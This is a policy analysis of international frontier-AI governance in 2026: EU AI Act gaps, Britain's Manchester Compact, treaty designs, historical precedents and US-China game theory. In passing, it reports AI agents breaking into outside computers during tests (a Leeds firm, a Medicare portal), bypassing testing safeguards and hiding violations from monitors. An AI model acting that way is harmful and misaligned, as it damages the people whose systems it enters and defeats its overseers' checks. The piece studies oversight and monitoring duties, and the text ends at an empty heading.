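The Commission faces a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed the Act's reach since October. Read literally, the exemption would leave a company's most dangerous experiments outside the law until the company decided to sell the resulting model.

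The Commission's best argument is probably that both companies already sell models with systemic risk in Europe and must assess a model's risks throughout its life, including during development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is stronger for a model later sold in the EU than for one never released. A case would at least settle whether the world's strictest frontier law covers internal use, where the Medicare breach began.

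### American objections

The Trump administration has objected to European technology rules in general more often than to the duties on frontier models. In July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies in response to an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. But American officials have also criticised the AI rules directly. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU urged the Commission to drop the draft Code of Practice.

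Meta has made the most detailed public complaint. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The uncertainty is real, as the argument over the research exemption shows. The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act is weaker, because companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did.

American politicians also object that Europe is regulating an industry that barely exists there. Most of the companies that bear the cost are American, and Europeans get some of the protection without building the models. The EU can answer that it applies the same rules to Mistral AI and to Chinese developers that sell in Europe. The US government has also weakened the complaint by restricting trade itself. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which left every European user without access to two models, interfered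 with trade more drastically than anything the AI Office has done.

The Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer under the Act, so nobody knows how Trump would respond to one. His reaction to the Google fine suggests he would treat such a fine as a trade dispute.

### What the agreements leave open

These agreements would do little for a victim in Britain, such as the engineering firm in Leeds where a Halyard agent broke in and copied files during a test. That would be true even if Halyard also sold models in France and had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code.

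| Instrument | Must anyone report the break-in? | Can anyone stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Summit commitments | No | Only Halyard, by its own judgement |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Only if national law requires it | Only under national law |
| EU AI Act and Code | Perhaps, to the AI Office in Brussels | The Commission, within the EU |

Even the AI Act might not require the report, because the model was being tested and the AI Office might not consider a break-in at a small firm serious. The office would also have no clear duty to pass a report on to London. If the office restricted the model, Halyard could still run it in California, where the agent started.

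None of these instruments regulates governments' own military models either. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the convention has a similar exclusion. A government could train a military model that no company was allowed to sell, and none of these instruments would require it to tell anyone.

None of the safety duties bind China when its companies develop models at home. China signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi but has not joined the convention, and the AI Act applies to its developers only if they offer models in Europe. The United States, which signed the convention but has not ratified it, is in largely the same position. No agreement yet obliges either government to stop its own developers from training a dangerous model.

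## What form could a binding standard take, and does Britain's G20 plan lead to one?

The Manchester Compact, as Burnham has described it so far, would be a political commitment among G20 governments, with no legal force. It could still lead to a binding standard if governments rewrote its principles as duties precise enough that a violation would be clear, and put them into a treaty or national statutes. The principle on reporting incidents is close to ready for this. Turning the others into duties would require technical knowledge that nobody has yet, or concessions that Britain has not asked for.

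### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He named the plan on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants urgent agreement:

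- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The announcement contains no thresholds, inspectorate or penalties, and does not mention a treaty. AISI is to supply some of the missing detail by publishing new international standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Britain then has until the Manchester summit in November 2027 to get an agreement.

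Britain's first task is to build consensus on technical standards, according to a Politico analysis of the plan summarised in Greek in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Politico expects trouble from American reservations, Chinese ambitions, the technology companies and disagreements inside the British government. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, adds that Burnham's first four months in office suggest his timetable could shift dramatically.

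Starting with technical standards makes sense because engineers from rival countries can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without their governments agreeing on what to ban. But a measurement standard does not oblige anyone to keep the danger it measures low.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers will put the planned international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation at home. If the talks fail, Britain could enter 2028 without either the agreement or the legislation.

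### Turning the guardrails into duties

Each duty must state what a government has to make its developers do, and include a number or a deadline so that others can tell when the government has broken it. The figures in this table are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

| Guardrail | Problem with the wording | A duty that a government could break |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Nobody knows how to guarantee it | Forbid developers to run a frontier model as an agent, even internally, unless their monitoring catches 95% of planted violations and staff can stop every copy within ten minutes |
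| Openness | "Quickly" and "incident" have no definition | Make developers report within 72 hours when a model enters an outside computer without permission, and tell the affected country within another day |
| Independent checks | No definition of "independent", and no right of access | Forbid release until an evaluator that the developer did not choose has had the model for 30 days |
| Public confidence | Confidence is an opinion, which governments do not control | Forbid release if expert testers can get help with a biological weapon in less than 40 hours of trying |

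Governments cannot honestly promise human control, but they can promise a working alarm, so the first duty covers monitoring. Suppose testers plant 59 violations in a developer's records and the monitoring system catches all of them. If the system really missed 5% of violations, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05,

so the testers would have fairly strong evidence that it misses fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra, which missed 19% of the known violations in AISI's test, would fail as a monitor. The weakness of this duty is that real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if a model has tried to hide them.

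The reporting duty is easier to write because an intrusion leaves records, and investigators can establish who knew about it and when. A 72-hour rule would have forced the US government either to penalise OpenAI for its delay in reporting the Medicare breach or to break the agreement.

People disagree about who should carry out independent checks. A company that a developer pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators don't have that incentive, but other governments may not trust them with a new model. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold their new models even from AISI.

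The duty on misuse cannot require perfect safeguards, because no developer has them. Requiring safeguards to withstand attack for a minimum number of hours is more realistic, although 40 would be demanding, since the better safeguards in AISI's comparison lasted just over seven. For open-weight models, the same duty would be close to a ban, because their developers could not rely on safeguards and would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge.

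### What a G20 promise is worth

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. Its leaders adopt texts by consensus, so any member present can block a sentence.

A G20 member can also stay away from a summit. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that leaders at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 adopted a declaration that covered AI, although the United States took no part. Britain could therefore get a compact without the United States, but the compact would then leave out the country where most of the developers are. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs support from both the United States and China.

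At their 2023 summit in New Delhi (not the AI summit there in 2026), G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) assesses what 20 members had done by October 2024 to keep that promise. Members scored +1 for both cooperating and furthering discussions, 0 for cooperating only, and −1 for neither. All 20 scored +1, including the United States, China and Russia.

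The promise to hold discussions was easy to keep. The evidence for Argentina's compliance included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN resolution that every country accepted. The scoring rules counted even a verbal reaffirmation as an action. Full compliance with this promise therefore does not indicate how the same governments would treat one that cost their companies money.

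The G20's latest text on technology discourages new rules. On 2 September 2026, ministers meeting in North Carolina endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States had proposed. Under the principles, ministers should apply existing sector rules where they can, limit new regulation to gaps in those rules, and weigh what would be lost by delaying a technology. They should also "preserve national sovereignty" and cooperate voluntarily. The principles are non-binding, and leaders are due to adopt them in Miami, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report. AISI's standards are therefore due just as leaders endorse a lighter approach.

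Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported the day before the endorsement that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Bloomberg's account lists avoiding such bodies among the principles, but the published text has no such clause. Burnham can also use some of what the text does contain. Ministers accepted new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and an AI system that escapes its developer's control is a good example. They also support international standards that set a result and let companies choose the method. Their accompanying statement, as published by the British government, promises to protect people from risks alongside promoting innovation. A voluntary compact would fit all of this, but a binding one would face the objection about sovereignty, though governments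 use their sovereignty whenever they join a treaty.

Developers have offered Burnham similarly general support. On 4 December the King hosted the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of his September meeting with AI companies in Scotland and the confidential talks that followed. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks, lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at the reception in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The principles call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they also leave people responsible for the most consequential decisions.

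The Ditchley Foundation states that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so a company could endorse them and still oppose every duty in the table above. They may still help Burnham a little, because a developer that has publicly accepted human accountability will find it awkward to argue that nobody should have to report when a model breaks into a hospital's computer systems. Sir John Lazar, who leads the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but wanted clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, which is roughly what a statute would have to settle.

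### From a compact to law

A compact could become law through **a convention**, and the Commons business committee has called for evidence on what one should contain. Governments dealt with ozone depletion in two steps. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on any chemical. They added the limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The Manchester Compact could be a similar first step, but unlike the Compact, the Vienna Convention was itself a treaty, with a procedure for adding protocols.

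G20 governments could instead pass **parallel national statutes**, as they did after the financial crisis. In 2009 the leaders agreed that banks should put standardised derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and absorb the loss if one fails. The United States legislated in 2010 and the EU in 2012, though no treaty obliged them to. Politico compares Burnham's ambition to that of Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009. But Brown's fellow leaders had just watched large banks collapse, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 have so far done little direct damage.

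The global minimum tax is a less encouraging precedent. G20 leaders endorsed a 15% minimum rate for large multinational companies in 2021, and Britain and the EU wrote it into law. The United States never adopted the agreed rules. In 2025 members of Congress proposed a retaliatory tax on countries that applied the rules to American companies, and the G7 agreed to exempt those companies from the main provisions. Parallel statutes on frontier AI could likewise end up exempting the country that has most of the developers.

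**A coalition of willing countries** could act without waiting for the rest. On 21 September, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) names the Netherlands as a supporter and notes that the United States and China are absent.

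Such a coalition would have more leverage than its lack of frontier developers suggests, mainly through its members' combined market. If it included the Netherlands, it could also in theory restrict chip production everywhere, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, and Washington would be very unlikely to let a Dutch government use them against American companies.

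Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) focuses more on when governments will act than on which route they take. It proposes that they prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties and agree red lines in advance, so that negotiators have something to sign if an AI crisis suddenly makes agreement possible. The response to the Chernobyl accident supports this. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They moved so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on notification the year before.

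A crisis can also produce a bad treaty that is aimed at the most recent failure, which is a reason to draft the text beforehand. AISI's standards could play the same role as the agency's guidelines, even if Manchester produces only a declaration.

### The main designs

Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements than the Manchester Compact. Scher and colleagues published a full treaty text in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Trager and colleagues proposed a system of certified national regulators in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Other proposals would ban a few specific acts or require only that governments report incidents.

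| | Who must join | What it forbids or requires | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling (MIRI) | The United States and China first, then every country with many AI chips | Bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that would get round the limit | No chips; sanctions and, in the last resort, force |
| Certified regulators (Trager and colleagues) | Countries with large markets, and those that make chips | Requires each country's regulator to meet a common standard | Members refuse their AI products and deny them chips |
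| Narrow prohibition | Countries able to do the forbidden thing | Bans one act, such as letting AI build its successor with no human control | Usually nothing |
| Incident notification | Countries with developers, and those at risk | Requires prompt reports to affected states | They get no reports |

#### A ceiling on training

MIRI's draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must be declared in advance and monitored. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the refinement of an existing model. The 10²⁴ ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of what the largest runs used in 2025. Companies could keep selling their existing models.

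The draft also limits hardware. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of AI chip from 2022, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The two limits work together. If each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, then 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the ceiling. A small group could therefore own unmonitored chips without being able to do much forbidden training on them, unless it secretly combined many such clusters.

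Better algorithms would gradually make the ceiling less effective. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over four years. MIRI proposes banning the research that produces such improvements and letting the treaty's technical body lower the ceiling. The ban follows from the treaty's aim, but it would make some ordinary computer science illegal, and a scientist's notes are much harder to control than a data centre.

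A government that shares MIRI's view of the danger has good reason to accept all this, but one that thinks extinction unlikely would give up medicines, economic growth and military strength for very little in return. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist.

#### Certified regulators

Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, by checking whether each country's regulator met minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The scheme covers only civilian AI.

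This would require less of governments than a world regulator would. The US would keep its own testers and secrets and would only have to show that its system worked. It might struggle to do that now, because the federal framework for early access is voluntary and unpublished. Britain would probably fail too, because developers can refuse AISI access.

The import ban is the difficult part. In 2023 few products depended on AI, and customs officers might have been able to identify them. By late 2026 AI writes much of the world's new software and helps to design physical goods, and nobody can tell by inspecting a washing machine which model wrote its code. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem after they banned imports of non-members' goods that contained ozone-destroying chemicals. They considered extending the ban to goods made with those chemicals but not containing them,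 such as electronics cleaned with solvent, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A workable AI ban would probably cover direct access to models but not goods made with their help.

How well the sanction works also depends on which countries are certified. If the United States failed certification or never applied, British hospitals would have to stop using American models, which would hurt Britain far more than it would hurt OpenAI.

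#### Narrow prohibitions and notification

A narrow prohibition requires governments to give up one thing that few of them want. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States and China have both joined the ban. Agreement was easier because these lasers offered little advantage in battle and the ban did not cover other military lasers.

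In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed a call for international "red lines" on AI to take effect by the end of 2026. Governments are about to miss that deadline. Some red lines would be easy to accept, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Burnham's proposed red line, against AI that improves itself without human control, would be harder to accept because developers expect to gain so much from automating their research. It would also have to specify how much human involvement is enough, a problem Casar's proposed ban also faces in Congress.

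A duty to notify would be even less demanding. It would leave companies free to build what they like and give other countries time to protect themselves. Under the Chernobyl convention, a state must report the time, place and nature of an accident that could send radiation across its borders. An AI version would cover a model breaking into computers in another country, and perhaps failed attempts too. Under such a rule, the Australian government could have learned of the Medicare breach in August.

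The duty would not stop a dangerous model, and a government might not report an embarrassing incident involving its own armed forces. The Chernobyl convention leaves reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and an AI convention would probably need the same exemption.

### Why some earlier standards held

Negotiators often point to three international regimes that changed what companies do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. The Basel rules, which central bankers first agreed in 1988, set how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs civil aviation, and its 193 members write detailed safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization.

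#### The price of staying out

All three put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from non-members, so countries that refused to join could no longer export CFCs to them. Richer members also paid poorer ones to comply, and China and India joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for this. Burnham has made a small offer of the same kind by opening AISI's expertise to other countries.

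Aviation has a similar penalty, imposed by individual countries. The international organisation audits national regulators but cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration also rates foreign regulators. After it downgraded Mexico's regulator in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. Trager and colleagues had in mind this kind of arrangement, which punishes a country for weak supervision without requiring proof that any particular aircraft is unsafe.

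The Basel rules are not a treaty, and the committee that writes them has no legal power. They spread because the Bank of England and the US authorities announced in January 1987 that they had agreed a common capital standard, and made clear that foreign banks in their markets might have to meet it. Japanese banks, which held less capital and were expanding quickly, needed access to both markets. Japan agreed to terms within months, and a wider group of countries adopted the first Basel rules the following year.

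This precedent fits Burnham's case worst, though it is the most tempting one for him. Britain had leverage in 1987 because every large bank needed access to London, but no frontier developer needs Britain in that way. A joint British and American standard could have the same effect today, but nearly all the leverage would be American.

The Basel rules also show that hesitation by the larger partner can delay the smaller one. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the last part of the current rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about when the United States would adopt them. British ministers give a similar reason for waiting to regulate frontier AI.

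#### Changing the rules without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators expected its first limits on ozone-depleting chemicals to be too weak, so they let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits for any chemical already on the list. The new limits bound every member without further ratification. A treaty on frontier AI would need a similar rule, because a compute threshold can go out of date before most parliaments could ratify an amendment. Governments accepted majority voting on CFCs because they knew roughly what they might lose, whereas a vote to lower a limit on training compute could close a country's most valuable industry.

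International aviation rules allow more freedom. A government that cannot or will not follow a standard can file a "difference", a notice to other countries of where its rules fall short. A similar provision for AI would let a country join while openly refusing, for example, to restrict open-weight models. Other members could then decide whether to trust its developers.

Banks' response to the Basel capital rules shows how companies adapt to a fixed measure. Under the first rules, a bank needed £8 billion of capital for £100 billion of ordinary business loans but only £4 billion for the same amount of home mortgages, which counted as half as risky. Banks moved towards assets that needed less capital, including some that turned out to be dangerous. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirement in the summer of 2007 and suffered a run in September. AI developers have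 the same incentive to stay just below a compute threshold.

#### Knowing what to require

The analogies are weakest on technical knowledge. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. A frontier developer has no harmless substitute to sell, since the abilities that help a bank's security team would also help someone trying to rob the bank. Aviation regulators have investigated crashes for a century and know a great deal about why aircraft fail, but AISI's directors cannot yet offer comparable knowledge about AI.

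Even when regulators understand a technology well, safety checks can fail if every country relies on one country's regulator. Other governments normally accepted American approval of Boeing's aircraft. After the second of two 737 Max crashes, which together killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the United States followed two days later. If Britain accepted CAISI's certificate for an American AI model, it would need a similar right to withdraw that acceptance quickly. A country can enforce such a decision against an aircraft by refusing to let it land, but it has no comparable way to keep out an AI model once the developer has published its weights.

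None of the three regimes required a great power to give up much military strength. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, which does little harm because airliners and bombers are different machines. But an AI model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid. A treaty that exempted military AI would leave out some of the most dangerous uses, while including it would require far more of states than these precedents did.

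#### What Manchester could adopt

Britain could also copy the ozone treaty's rule for taking effect, which required ratification by countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. This prevented a group of minor users from binding themselves while production carried on elsewhere. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on countries' shares of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. On those figures, a two-thirds rule would require the United States but not China. Requiring both would take a threshold above 85%, which would let either country block the treaty.

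That rule suits a training ceiling, under which a country that joins alone gives its rivals an advantage. A notification agreement doesn't need it, because a government loses little by reporting incidents before others do. The Chernobyl convention took effect after only three states had accepted it. Britain could open a similar agreement on AI incidents for signature at Manchester, alongside the compact, and each member could require any developer that sells to its citizens to report break-ins on its territory. Halyard would then have to tell the British government about the server in Leeds even if the US government never signed.

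## Would Washington and Beijing accept binding limits?

Neither government has offered to limit the models its own companies may build. The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. China supports global rules in principle, but its main proposals would not limit training or what a model can do. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents, so they would probably accept a duty to warn each other long before they accepted a limit.

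### The American position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the message at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. American officials expressed a similar position to G20 ministers in September 2026, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

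Trump opposed AI regulation on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, but reports differ on one important word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

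"Robust" and "globalist" sound alike, so somebody probably misheard. If Trump said "robust", he was ruling out strict American laws as well as international ones, whereas "globalist" would cover only international ones. "Globalist" fits his record better, since his officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Either version makes a binding international standard less likely, and Trump added that "we won't allow that to happen".

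Washington had apparently not responded publicly to the Manchester Compact by 5 December, five days after Burnham named it. The compact would create no legal duty, so it is less demanding than what Trump rejected in Shenzhen. A clearer answer may come in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi Jinping are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

American AI policy has also changed quickly before, as in June. In September, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported divisions among the officials who were asking other countries to follow their lead. Trump's statements are good evidence of what he would sign today, but weaker evidence of what he would sign after a serious accident.

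### What the two governments wrote down

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while the United States saw them as a matter of national security.

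That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of July 2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials then planned a first session for September under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. One analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the two sides to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

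Xi's visit to Washington at the end of September produced the year's clearest text. Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is expected "by November 2026" in the White House version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version.

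Washington and Beijing could not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or requires anyone to report. On 11 November Bessent said the governments would use the channel to notify each other promptly of serious incidents, and that they also planned to exchange good practice on testing models before release. He gave no start date and did not explain how alerts would work (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). The September text would not have required Washington to tell Beijing if the model that entered the Medicare portal had entered a hospital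 server in Shanghai.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen eight days after Bessent's remarks, and accounts of the meeting differ. China's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), says Xi said that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), says Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it mentions no agreement on AI safety.

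Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and reports that the leaders agreed to establish them.

Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both presidents wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

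| Date | Subject | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue, and a channel for incidents | Statements by both governments |
| November 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | China's account, as Xi's own view |
| November 2026 | Guardrails | Trump's remarks and press reports |
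| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent's interview |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer starts a system which then picks thousands of targets by itself. The two governments also may not want much more than this understanding. In February 2026 both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 countries endorsed at a summit in Spain.

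An unwritten promise can still hold. In 1962 President Kennedy secretly assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey, but refused to put it in writing. The missiles were gone by the following April. The Soviet government could check whether the missiles had left, but China has no comparable way to check whether an American commander overruled a machine.

### What Beijing wants

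In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, calling for AI to stay under human control, an equal right for all countries to develop it, and a central role for the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. A year later Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

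These proposals suit Chinese interests. The call for an "equal right" to develop AI is partly a complaint about American chip controls. China also has many supporters at the UN, as the vote on the scientific panel showed. Beijing is more willing than Washington to discuss global rules, but it has not said what it would give up for them. A promise of human control commits a government to very little until somebody defines the term.

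China regulates AI at home more strictly than Britain or the United States does. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, officials test a chatbot before the public can use it, so China already has something close to licensing. Much of the testing concerns political content, since the rules require services to uphold "core socialist values".

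The rules cover services for the public in China, so they do not apply to a developer that uses a model only inside the company or offers it only to foreigners. Chinese law would therefore have had the same gap as the other countries' laws in a case like the Medicare breach. Since November 2025, China has also required network operators to report significant cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. However, this duty falls mainly on the victim of a hack, and in the Australian case the report needed to come from the developer.

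On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a London data centre, but a British customer could still use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated remote use of Anthropic's models as an export.

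The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

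These controls would decide which foreigners get Chinese technology and would not slow its development. But they do give Beijing a list of sensitive technologies and a licensing office, both of which it would need to enforce a treaty against its own companies.

### Why each side might race

A simple game shows why two governments that both fear dangerous AI might still race to build it. Each chooses whether to restrain its developers or let them race. The payoffs are illustrative, with the American one listed first.

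| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back and 5 by racing, so it races. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it still races. China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

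Now suppose that a treaty takes 2 points from a country caught racing while the other restrains, and that the chance of catching it is *p*. Cheating is then worth, on average,

5 − 2*p*,

which is less than 4 only if *p* is greater than ½. If each country expects the other to comply and thinks that cheating is more likely than not to come out, restraint holds. A harsher penalty makes up for weaker detection. If the penalty were 4, a chance of just over one in four would be enough.

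No court can impose such a penalty on the United States or China. The most likely punishment is that the other side stops complying too. The cheater would then get 2 points instead of 4 in the next round, a loss of 2. This deters cheating only if there is a next round, so it would not deter a country that expected a permanent lead.

Washington already uses chip controls, which weakens them as a threat. On 16 November it tightened them by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that this was three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Washington could offer to relax the controls if China kept an agreement, which would give China something to lose. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and the chip controls among the questions the two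 governments still have to settle.

The dilemma also depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. Suppose racing alone is worth only 3, because a developer in a hurry may lose control of its own model. If China restrains, the United States now gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States still gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Each country does best by matching the other, so it will restrain only if it trusts the other to do the same.

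The amount of trust can be worked out. If the United States thinks that China will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth

3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = *q* + 2.

Restraint is better for a government when 4*q* > *q* + 2, or *q* > ⅔, where *q* is the probability that the other government also shows restraint. So even if neither is tempted to cheat, each has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will show restraint.

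Good monitoring would make the first game more like the second. If racing were always detected and carried a penalty of 2, the value of racing alone would fall from 5 to 3. If the chance of detection were only 75%, racing alone would be worth 3.5, and each government would need to be more than 80% sure that the other would comply before complying itself. A treaty therefore needs both monitoring and some initial trust between the two governments.

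### Which game are they playing?

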